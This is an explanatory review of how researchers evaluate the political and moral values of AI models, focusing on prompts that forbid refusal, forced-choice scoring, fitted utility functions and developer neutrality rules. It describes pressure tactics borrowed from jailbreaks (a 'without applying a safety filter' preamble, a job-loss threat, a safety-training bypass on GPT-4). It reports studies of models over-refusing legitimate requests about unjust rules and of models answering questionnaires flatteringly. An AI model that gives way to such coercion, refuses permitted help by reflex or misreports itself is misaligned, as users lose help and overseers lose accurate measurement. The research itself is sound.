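# Evaluation prompts that forbid refusal, and what they measure about the values of AI models

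## Why evaluators tell models not to refuse

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies turn them into chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. People ask these assistants political and moral questions, so researchers want to know which values the answers express. They usually run a value evaluation, a test in which they infer a model's opinions, moral priorities or personality from its answers to set questions. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that researchers studying political attitudes take the questions from standard questionnaires in political science and social psychology.

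Unlike most people, an AI assistant given a questionnaire may not answer the questions. If asked for its opinion on the proposition "the rich are too highly taxed", it may reply that it has none, or list arguments for each side. Many evaluators therefore add a line to the prompt (the text the model receives) to make the model choose anyway. Any text with that purpose is a refusal-suppressing instruction. Researchers disagree about what the resulting answers are worth.

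### From answers to a score

The tax proposition comes from the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 propositions. For each one, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

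The test's exact weights are proprietary. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one, while the remaining proposition counts towards neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the result by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one. Five such changes on economic propositions would move a model more than a quarter of the way across the axis, so how a model came to give each answer matters a good deal.

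A coordinate is C = b + Σ w_q(a_q), where b is a constant, a_q is the answer to proposition q, and w_q(a_q) is the number of points for that answer. Only the four permitted answers have point values, so if a model answers "I don't take sides on this", the sum is missing a term.

Other value evaluations have the same gap. *Who Is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave models thirteen psychological scales, including a 44-item personality inventory. The respondent rates each statement in the inventory from 1 to 5, and the score for a trait is the average rating of its items. In tests built on moral dilemmas, the score is often just the share of "yes" answers.

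Evaluators can handle missing answers in several ways. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of how models estimate the popularity of US presidential candidates, left out of its plots any model whose replies did not yield usable percentages. The moral-reasoning benchmark *CORDA* (2026) scores a refusal as whatever happens if nobody acts, so a model that will not say whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley is scored as having let the trolley kill five people. That is defensible for a dilemma with a time limit, but the tax proposition has no such default outcome.

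Evaluators can also deal with refusals by asking again. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) discarded any reply to their worldview survey that a program could not read, reshuffled the options and repeated the question, up to eight attempts in all. This procedure would also discard a refusal written in ordinary prose. A model that declined half the time, at random, would use up all eight attempts on only about one question in 256, so the published results would show it answering nearly always. Adding a sentence to the prompt to prevent refusals is easier than any of these methods.

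### Why assistants decline, and how

After its initial training on a vast body of text, a model will continue almost any passage. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, and much of its reluctance to answer comes from this later stage. Huang and colleagues attribute the reluctance to safety training, saying that developers design most models to avoid questions about personal feelings and subjective experience. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, similarly say that this training aims to make models avoid ideological stances rather than express a clear one. Some developers also have written rules on political neutrality. Elections seem to call for extra caution, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* conjectures that the refusals it met were deliberate guardrails. These refusals were oddly selective, as Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris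 but answered for Donald Trump.

Refusals on moral dilemmas became more common as this training spread. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) found a refusal rate of 12.1% for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and much higher rates in newer ones. Today the same model can give its view on one contested question and withhold it on another. In June 2026 *The Economist* put survey questions to 25 leading models, and the blog Why Evolution Is True quotes some of the replies in *More biases of AI models* (2026). On whether schools should teach that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude laid out the arguments without taking a side. On whether the very rich usually deserve their success, a question close to the tax proposition, all three gave a view.

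The word "refusal" is also imprecise. Declining, as the term is used here, covers any reply that takes no position, and it comes in at least four forms. Asked about the tax proposition, a model may disclaim opinions altogether ("As an AI, I don't have personal opinions"), argue both sides, say that it depends on details such as the country and the tax, or say that it will not answer. Only the last is an outright refusal, and it is the rarest of the four in the best count available. For *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) read 100 replies that did not pick one of the test's four options. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. The researchers also found arguments for both sides in 63 of the same 100 replies, arguments for one side in 22 and a refusal to answer in 6. A reply that argues for one side can still disclaim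 all opinions. A scoring program discards such a reply as invalid, though a reader might well call it a position.

The evaluator's definition of a refusal can more than triple the count. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) collected 1,000 answers to a trolley dilemma from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A strict rule classified 436 of them as non-answers because they were mainly a way of declining. A looser rule moved 299 of those to another category because they went on to discuss the dilemma, which left 137. Another 54 replies contained no refusal language but still did not commit to an answer.

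Adding a neutral answer option does not solve the problem either. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human respondents in which a middle category such as "maybe" made answers more ambiguous, and conclude that offering such a category is different from letting respondents decline to answer. For example, someone who answers that the rich pay about the right amount of tax is expressing a view on taxation, while someone who declines to answer is not.

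### The instructions

The mildest kind restricts the form of the reply. Huang and colleagues told each model that it was an assistant "who can only reply numbers from MIN to MAX", because numbers are easier to process and models decline less. "Only answer with the label" restricts replies to multiple-choice questions in the same way. It allows the model to answer "2) Disagree" to the tax proposition, but not to add the paragraph about tax brackets that it might otherwise have included. Some models disobey such instructions and decline anyway. *My Answer is C* (2024) used a prompt that asked for a single letter, and one model began its reply by saying that it had no personal opinions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) opened every prompt with answer rules and still got "I cannot answer this question" from several models.

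Evaluators can restrict the form of an answer without forbidding refusal. *Think Again!* (2025) required a single letter with no explanation, but told the model to select a designated refusal option if it refused to answer. The worked examples in the prompt make this instruction less clear, though. One asks whether taxes on high earners should go up, lists five options from a significant rise to a significant cut with no refusal option, and gives "Yes, slightly" as the sample reply.

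A demand to choose goes further than a demand for brevity, because it also limits which answers the model may give. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that appended "please choose one of the following" to every prompt, and their own experiments included "You have to pick one of the four options". Their free-text version asked for a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". It allows the model to write a long essay on taxing the rich, with any number of qualifications, but the essay must take a side.

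Debevc and colleagues come close to forbidding refusal in a preamble that asks the model to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". They included it to see whether such wording changes the scores, not as a serious attempt to defeat a model's safeguards. For the tax proposition, whose premise is that the rich pay too much, the preamble also comes close to asking the model to agree.

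Some evaluators reassure the model instead. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) presented dilemmas about self-driving cars with a standing instruction that the experiment was hypothetical and that "No one is actually harmed". This suits life-and-death cases, where a model might decline to choose a victim. Giving an opinion on tax harms nobody, so on a tax question the assurance could only present the answer as part of an experiment, with no bearing on what the model would tell a real person.

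Threats, by contrast, make staying neutral harmful to someone. Röttger and colleagues added "or I will lose my job" to their demand that the model choose, an idea they took from attacks that exploit a model's training to avoid harm. The question about taxation then becomes partly a question about whether to stay neutral and get the user fired.

An assigned persona, a character or identity that the prompt gives the model, removes the model's usual reason for declining to answer, which is that an AI system has no opinions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used one-line personas such as "You are a philosopher." and "You are a tax accountant." to see how far a role shifts a model's answers. They were not trying to suppress refusals, but such a line can still have that effect, because an accountant can be expected to have a view on whether the rich pay too much tax. That view may not be the model's own.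 With the explicitly political personas in Debevc and colleagues' study, such as an authoritarian of the right, the prompt almost determines the answer.

The strongest condition bypasses the model's safety training. Huang and colleagues ran their personality scales on GPT-4 before and after applying a published technique for doing this. The multilingual trolley study altered four openly available models to make them refuse less, but some refusals remained. After such a change, a model may answer a question about taxing the rich differently. The new answer may not be an opinion the model had been withholding, because safety training affects more than whether a model refuses.

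An evaluator can also force a choice through the scoring method, without any instruction. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answer labels as the next piece of text, without having it write a reply. They ignored every other continuation and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. If a model gave a 90% chance to opening with "As an AI" and 10% to the four labels together, rescaling would turn that 10% into 100% of its recorded opinion.

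All of these produce forced answers, which a model gives when the prompt or format does not let it decline. A volunteered answer is a position the model takes when it is free to decline.

### How common the practice is

Röttger and colleagues searched the literature up to 12 February 2024 and found 12 articles that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options every time. The other two allowed freer replies and used a classifier to sort them into agreement and disagreement. Several of the ten did not publish the exact wording of their prompts, so it is hard to tell how strongly they pushed the model to choose.

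That count covers one questionnaire and a little over a year of research. Later work describes the same habit without measuring how common it is. Wachter and colleagues examined a dozen political tests in use. They say their most important finding about earlier research is that most tests force a reply onto a fixed scale and give no way to leave a question unanswered. Two studies from late 2026, one by Debevc and colleagues and one by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, rely mainly on forced choices. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) instead varies the pressure to answer, using unforced, semi-forced and forced prompts.

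Evaluators give two reasons for telling models not to refuse. One is practical, since the test needs an answer from the list. Röttger and colleagues, who criticize the practice, accept that most of the models they tried could not complete the Political Compass Test without some forcing. The second reason, unlike the first, assumes a theory of what models are like, in which they have underlying views or biases that refusals hide. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose study was one of the ten, say such a prompt gives the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". *POW* (2025), which had models write short essays instead of ticking boxes, recommends its method on the similar grounds that it leads to fewer refusals and so gives a more accurate picture of where the model stands.

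### What a forced answer could be evidence of

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. Glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. One object can have many dispositions at once. A model might tend to decline to answer when a user asks plainly about the tax proposition, and tend to pick "disagree" when the prompt forbids declining. Its default behaviour, which is what most users see, is what it does with no added pressure and no assigned character.

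Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) says that mainstream machine-learning research hardly discusses it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* also divides construct validity into parts, which raise three questions about the tax proposition. Do the permitted answers cover the range of possible positions if they leave out taking no position? Is the forced "disagree" consistent with what the model says about taxes elsewhere? Does it predict what a user will read after asking for help with an essay on taxes? A model that picks "disagree" a hundred times out of a hundred is reliable,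 but its reliability doesn't answer any of these questions.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) raises a separate objection, that the Political Compass Test is not a scientifically valid instrument. Even with a better questionnaire, evaluators would still have to decide what to do when a model declines to answer.

Suppose a model declines the tax proposition by default and answers "disagree" when forced. Perhaps it already had a view and training taught it not to share it. Perhaps declining was itself an expression of the model's values, and the instruction replaced it with something else. Or the forced answer may reflect a real disposition that appears only under pressure, in which case it is evidence of how the model behaves under pressure but little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A hidden view should come out much the same however the evaluator extracts it and should leave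 traces in ordinary conversations about tax, but there is no reason to expect either from an answer that the instruction created.

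## The view that forbidding refusal uncovers hidden values

One explanation of a forced "disagree" on the tax proposition is that the model already held that opinion. On this account, the model gets its values mostly from the text it learns from, and late in training, developers teach it to decline questions it would otherwise have answered. An instruction not to decline stops the refusals without changing those values, so the forced answer shows them.

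Different researchers make different parts of this argument. Huang and colleagues attribute the reluctance to answer to safety training, and they bypassed that training in GPT-4 to get answers that "reflect the true thoughts of GPT-4". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They add that direct questions may produce a denial, but that the overall pattern of the model's choices "uncovers these implicit values". Neither group directly tests whether removing the option to decline changes the values.

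Röttger and colleagues attribute this view to Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Gray*, because of a line about offering a model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". They misread the line, which describes open questions with no list of answers and no demand to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues thought forced tests were "becoming inapplicable", since newer models gave a disclaimer instead of choosing an answer.

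Their data support parts of the argument. In December 2022, ChatGPT gave noncommittal answers to only 4 of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test. By May 2023, its successor took a direct position on only a small proportion of them. Later models in OpenAI's series generally declined more often, with one exception. To place the newer models on the compass, the researchers replaced each missing answer with an older OpenAI model's answer. This substitution is fair only if the newer model still held the older one's views despite declining to state them, which is the point in dispute.

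ChatGPT also took sides in answers that included disclaimers. Asked whether free trade is preferable to tariffs for the United States, it said it had no personal opinions and then argued only for free trade. The researchers extracted the arguments from many such answers and had ChatGPT sort them. On social topics whose wording leaned authoritarian, they counted 144 libertarian arguments, 41 authoritarian ones, and 335 that fitted neither label. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT had a leaning despite its disclaimers, and the researchers found it without forbidding the model to do anything.

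### What personality tests do about flattery

People also tend to choose questionnaire answers that make a good impression over true ones, as when a job applicant claims every good quality on a form. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) call this socially desirable responding in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. One remedy is the forced-choice questionnaire, which pairs statements such as "I work hard" and "I am kind to strangers" and asks which describes the respondent better, so the applicant can no longer claim every quality. The paper cites several meta-analyses, which pool earlier experiments, in which this format reduced faking compared with ordinary rating scales, especially when respondents had a lot at stake.

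An assistant trained to please is somewhat like that applicant. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they worried that flattery distorts "the assessment of true personality traits" on rating scales. The forced-choice version separated the models more clearly, and its scores depended less on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. These are useful properties in a test, but the steady scores could equally come from a habit that appears only when a model has to choose between two statements.

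Forcing a choice between two statements doesn't prevent flattering answers if one statement sounds better, because the respondent can pick that one. Okada and colleagues therefore had two models rate 98 personality statements for social desirability on a nine-point scale. They then paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. These pairs greatly weakened the effect of telling a model to make a good impression.

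The Political Compass Test does not match its answers in this way. Either "agree" or "disagree" may sound much more acceptable to a model that has learned which opinions people approve of, and the model can still choose that answer when it is forbidden to refuse. The matched questionnaire was also less coercive than its name suggests, because respondents marked a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", and the middle point favours neither statement.

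Okada and colleagues treat the scores as tendencies to respond in a certain way under standard prompts, not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. They could check the scores for accuracy only because they had assigned each model a series of invented characters with known traits. When a model answers as itself, there are no known traits to check its scores against.

### From forced choices to a utility function

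Psychologists can score forced-choice questionnaires by giving each statement a hidden number, called its utility, and treating every choice as a comparison between two of these numbers. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of statistics to investigate whether language models have values at all or merely repeat a jumble of opinions from their training text.

The study used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presented two of these as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers generally gave each prompt to a model ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, from very small ones to the leading systems of 2024.

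The next step was to look for one ranking that would explain all the choices. In their Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome o varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(o), with variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs but only a thousand numbers to fit, so there is no guarantee that a good match exists.

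Large models did have a consistent ranking of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted choices that were not used in the fitting, and the predictions improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rare. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in one in four sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than one in a hundred. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the ranking also stayed much the same across seven languages, reworded questions and different option labels.

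Two of the results go beyond the forced format. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors called linear probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed that outcome alone. The estimates were better for larger models. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude from all this that values "emerge in a meaningful sense" in language models.

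Their most quoted findings are exchange rates. They asked about different numbers of people, N, from each country, X, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

Here a_X and b_X are constants for that country. The numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same height give an exchange rate between their citizens. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The same method ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

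Later work has repeated much of this. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities over religions, animal species, countries and policies for seven newer models. The fits predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but offering a model its preferred outcomes as a reward did not improve its writing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) again found that more capable models were more coherent, this time in choices among real tasks. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) extended the approach to education, searching for "latent" preferences by posing all 10,296 pairings of 144 scenarios ten times each.

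### A habit would look coherent too

High coherence shows that models don't answer these questions at random, but it is much weaker evidence that they care about the outcomes, because a fixed rule for breaking ties would produce the same data.

Suppose a model treats all human lives as equally valuable. Asked to choose between one life in Japan and one in the United States, it cannot answer that they are equal, because only "A" and "B" are allowed. It might choose at random, in which case the fit would correctly assign equal utilities. It might also always answer "A". Mazeika and colleagues found that several models do this and argue that it expresses indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even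 split, which made the fitted utilities predict better and convincingly corrects for habits about position.

Habits that depend on the content of the options are harder to deal with. If the model breaks ties by naming whichever country comes first in the alphabet, swapping the options doesn't change its answer, its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function fits them perfectly. The formula also converts frequency into distance, so a rule the model always follows looks like a strong preference. A more realistic rule is "when in doubt, help the poorer country", which an assistant might well pick up in training and which would look just as coherent.

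Defenders can answer that a tie-breaker should stop mattering once the numbers differ, as it did with the money and the car. If GPT-4o really gives up ten lives for one, it is doing more than breaking ties. But the published rates come from fitted curves. Suppose a model is asked about 1, 10 and 100 lives in each of five countries, and it always saves the larger number, using alphabetical order only when the numbers are equal. It will rank the fifteen outcomes in a single line, with the five countries next to each other at each number. If the fit spaces the outcomes evenly, moving from the last country to the first raises an outcome by four steps, and multiplying the lives by ten raises it by five. The curves then imply a rate of 10^(4/5), or about six lives for one, for a model that would never sacrifice two people to save one.

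Asking models plainly to choose between two American lives and one Japanese life would help to separate the explanations. Offering a neutral answer would also help. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found more uniform ratings across countries when a neutral answer was available.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, address the philosophers' complaint that representations like these utility functions "come cheap". They test whether a preference survives when the preferred option improves. Someone who prefers a decent flat to a horse, for example, should also prefer an excellent flat to a horse. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and used seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They compared every version with 30 other statements, which gave 3,000 sequences of seven comparisons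 per model. A sequence passes if the model never becomes less likely to choose the statement as the statement improves.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, passed on 41.3% of the sequences when it answered at once and on 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both times, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict in that a single small dip fails a whole sequence, but a model that chooses the statement equally often at every level still passes. It therefore detects contradictions but would miss many tie-breaking habits. These results don't conflict with the accurate predictions of Zhou and Ackerman, who tested their utilities on new pairings of the same outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes themselves, and a hidden value should remain consistent across such changes.

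Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues raises a problem for the idea that a model's values lie beneath a trained surface. They further trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 forced-choice questions, using answers from a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on questions held out of the training rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities. If they are right, late training can produce the values that forced choices reveal, just as it can produce refusals, and it is unclear why only the values should count as the model's own.

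### GPT-4's "true thoughts"

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with and without the bypass. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but the scores can still be used to check the claim that a bypass reveals what a model is really like.

With the bypass, agreeableness fell from 4.8 to 3.9 and conscientiousness from 4.7 to 3.9, on scales from 1 to 5. Psychopathy, which covers impulsiveness and lack of empathy, rose from 1.2 to 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues concluded that the bypassed model behaved more like humans.

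| Score (range) | GPT-4 | GPT-4, bypassed | People | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (1–5) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Conscientiousness (1–5) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neuroticism (1–5) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Extraversion (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Psychopathy (1–9) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Optimism (0–24) | 16.2 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 12 |
| Lying (0–21) | 18.0 | 17.5 | about 7 | 10.5 |

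GPT-4 may have looked more human because it answered more carelessly. Random answers move a respondent's average towards the middle of every scale, and on most of these traits, people's averages are nearer the middle than GPT-4's very flattering ones were.

Of the twelve personality scores, nine moved towards the human average and ten towards the midpoint. The difference is psychopathy, where the bypassed model's score moved past the human average of 2.5 and stopped just short of the midpoint. GPT-4's scores for interest in eight broad fields of work also moved closer together, from a range of 2.9 to 4.1 to between 3.2 and 3.5 with the bypass. Huang and colleagues remark on the "more central focus" of these answers.

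Random answering can't explain all of the changes, though. If a fraction q of the answers becomes random, a score s should move to (1 − q)s + qm, where m is the midpoint. The change in agreeableness would require half of the answers to be random, and the change in psychopathy would require more than nine-tenths. Optimism and all three scores for love of money moved away from both the midpoint and the human average, so the "more human" reading doesn't explain them either.

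The Lying scale is a more direct test. Its 21 yes-or-no questions are meant to catch people who present themselves too favourably, for instance by saying that all their habits are good and desirable. If the bypass had made GPT-4 stop presenting itself this way, its score should have fallen a lot. It fell only from 18.0 to 17.5, while people score about 7. The result also counts against the idea that GPT-4 answered every question more carelessly, since its neuroticism score on the same questionnaire moved about two-fifths of the way to the midpoint while its Lying score barely changed. The scale may not work on a computer program, which can truthfully deny many small human failings. If so, the high score is not evidence that GPT-4 flatters itself, but other scales written for people also become harder to trust.

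Huang and colleagues did test whether scores were linked to behaviour. When they told GPT-3.5 to act as a psychopath or a liar, it scored higher on the dark traits and wrote more unsafe answers to a separate set of questions. So the scales can detect a change of character that also affects other answers. But they checked this only with assigned personas on GPT-3.5, not with the bypassed GPT-4.

GPT-4's ordinary scores were also forced answers, because they came from the numbers-only prompt. The study therefore compared two ways of getting past a refusal, and they produced two different personalities. At most one of these methods can have left GPT-4's values unchanged. A defender of the view could say that the numbers-only prompt removed only the refusals, while the bypass also removed the flattery, but then the Lying score should have dropped.

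## The view that declining is part of what the model values

On this view, a refusal expresses one of the values under study, and evaluators who use a prompt or a bypass to get past it are wrong to assume otherwise. Developers train models to stay neutral on questions like whether the rich are too highly taxed. When a model declines such a question, it gives more weight to not influencing people's political views than to answering directly. A prompt that forbids declining stops the model from acting on that priority, and the test then records "disagree" for a model that held it shouldn't take a side.

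Röttger and colleagues argue more cautiously that if a model takes a side only when forced, "it seems unjustified to draw conclusions about the model" from the side it took. They add that neutrality and ambivalence are reasonable responses to a proposition, even though the Political Compass Test doesn't offer them as options. The replies they read were also too varied for a longer list of options to capture.

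A tax official may refuse to tell the public what she thinks of the top rate of tax because she believes officials should be impartial. She probably still has an opinion about the rate, and under enough pressure she might give it. So even if declining expresses a value, there may also be an undisclosed opinion. A profile that recorded only the opinion would leave out her commitment to impartiality, which determines how she treats the public.

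Röttger and colleagues argue that an evaluator can't tell from a forced answer alone whether it is an opinion like the official's or whether the model produced it only because the prompt demanded an answer. Other evidence, such as the one-sided arguments that Ghafouri and colleagues found beneath ChatGPT's disclaimers, might settle which it is in a particular case.

### What developers ask for

Two large developers have published how they want their models to handle political questions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to give relevant context on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, "without taking a stance". In an example close to the tax proposition, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, and the approved reply gives arguments on both sides, such as revenue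 for public services and the risk that capital will leave the country, without choosing between them. When another user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI approves of a reply that disclaims any opinion, and also of one that calls the topic complex and describes both sides.

OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, so a model should help users explore a question without steering them. But OpenAI also calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the status quo. It wants models to answer plainly when there is no real moral dispute, for example by saying that slavery is wrong or that tall people should be allowed to play sports. The rules therefore favour some forms of declining, such as arguing both sides, but discourage outright refusal.

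The company grades its models by a similar standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the replies for five kinds of bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, dismissing the user's view, amplifying that view, covering only one side, and declining a political question without a reason that the Spec accepts. Personal opinions were among the most common faults, while refusals were rare. OpenAI counts it as an error when a model answers "disagree" to the tax proposition as its own view, and a forced test can't produce a score unless the model makes that error.

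Anthropic trains Claude for something similar. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024, written in Claude's voice. In one of them, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions but adds, about controversies such as abortion and gun control, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This trait is much closer to a statement of values than to a list of forbidden topics.

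Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one issue from opposing political sides. Models were supposed to help both sides equally thoroughly, and refusals counted against them. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%, Meta's Llama 4 9%, and Grok 4 almost never. Most of the tasks were essays, stories, jokes and analyses, which don't require a model to give its own opinion, so these rates are poor evidence of how often a model withholds it. They do show that refusing is different from being even-handed, since Llama 4 refused most often and had the lowest score for even-handedness, 66%, while Grok 4 scored 96%.

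OpenAI has revised its Spec several times since October 2025, apparently without changing its position on neutrality. The entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* deal largely with teenage users and mention no change to the political rules. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 29 October 2026 revision reorganized the document around five values. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, writes that one of these is human autonomy, which includes people's freedom to form their own views. Objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them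 similar in philosophy and practice.

### When a user insists

If any user can turn off a model's neutrality, perhaps a demand to choose a side turns it off without changing the model's values. OpenAI allows neutrality to be turned off when the instruction names a viewpoint. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply argues against affirmative action. Readers wouldn't take that reply as evidence of the model's own opinion, because the developer chose the side.

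An instruction that suppresses refusal usually requires the model to pick a side without specifying which. The 2025 Spec has an example of this too, in which a user says they will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "yes". OpenAI also wants the model in this case to remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. An instruction like "Only answer with the label" would rule out the reminder and leave the evaluator with no sign that the model had flipped a coin.

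If a model followed these examples closely, its forced answers would be firm on slavery and random on taxing the rich. An evaluator could check by putting the tax proposition to the model in a hundred separate conversations, and it should agree in about half. The older models that Röttger and colleagues tested don't seem to have answered at random. GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings of the question. Both models predate the Spec, so they weren't breaking its rules, but their consistency favours the hidden-values side because it is hard to explain if forced answers are just noise.

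Even for newer models, a published rule describes what the developer wants, which may differ from what the model does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The prompts were also everyday ones, so the results are little guide to what happens when a user insists. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals, but worse at avoiding political manipulation.

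One could also object that neutrality is OpenAI's value and the model is only following instructions, but that would apply equally to a forced "disagree", which can also come from training, as the citizens' assembly experiment showed. OpenAI does say something like this about the goal of benefiting humanity. It wants models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative.

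### Refusing without judging

A more serious objection is that the model may decline without using judgement. People who value something usually respond to reasons that bear on it. If certain words make a model decline regardless of the facts, it doesn't seem to value declining.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) looked for this pattern in requests for help getting round rules. The rule was fair in the control cases. In the others, it didn't deserve to be followed, at least in that situation, because, for instance, the authority had no right to impose it, it was absurd, somebody had applied it retroactively, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. A language model wrote the requests, and automated checks removed any in which the injustice wasn't obvious. The researchers sent the requests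 to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies.

The models failed to help in 14,650 of 19,430 replies about indefensible rules, or 75.4%. Pattison and colleagues count all of these as refusals, including sympathetic replies that gave plenty of general advice but left users unable to do what they had asked about. The risk of spreading dangerous knowledge explains only part of this, because the models still refused 59.6% of the time when the request required no such knowledge. Yet in 57.5% of all replies about indefensible rules, the model considered whether the rule deserved obedience. The researchers conclude that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy, but that this reasoning has little influence on whether they help.

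Their percentages also show that considering the case against the rule was only weakly connected to helping. Models considered that case in 56.5% of refusals. Together with the overall figures, this implies that they helped in about 26% of the replies in which they considered it and 23% of those in which they didn't. Longer reasoning didn't make helping more likely either, at least in GPT-5.4, which assisted with 9.7% of the requests with its thinking mode on and 9.9% with it off. However, the 26% and 23% combine very different models, so they could hide a stronger connection within some of them.

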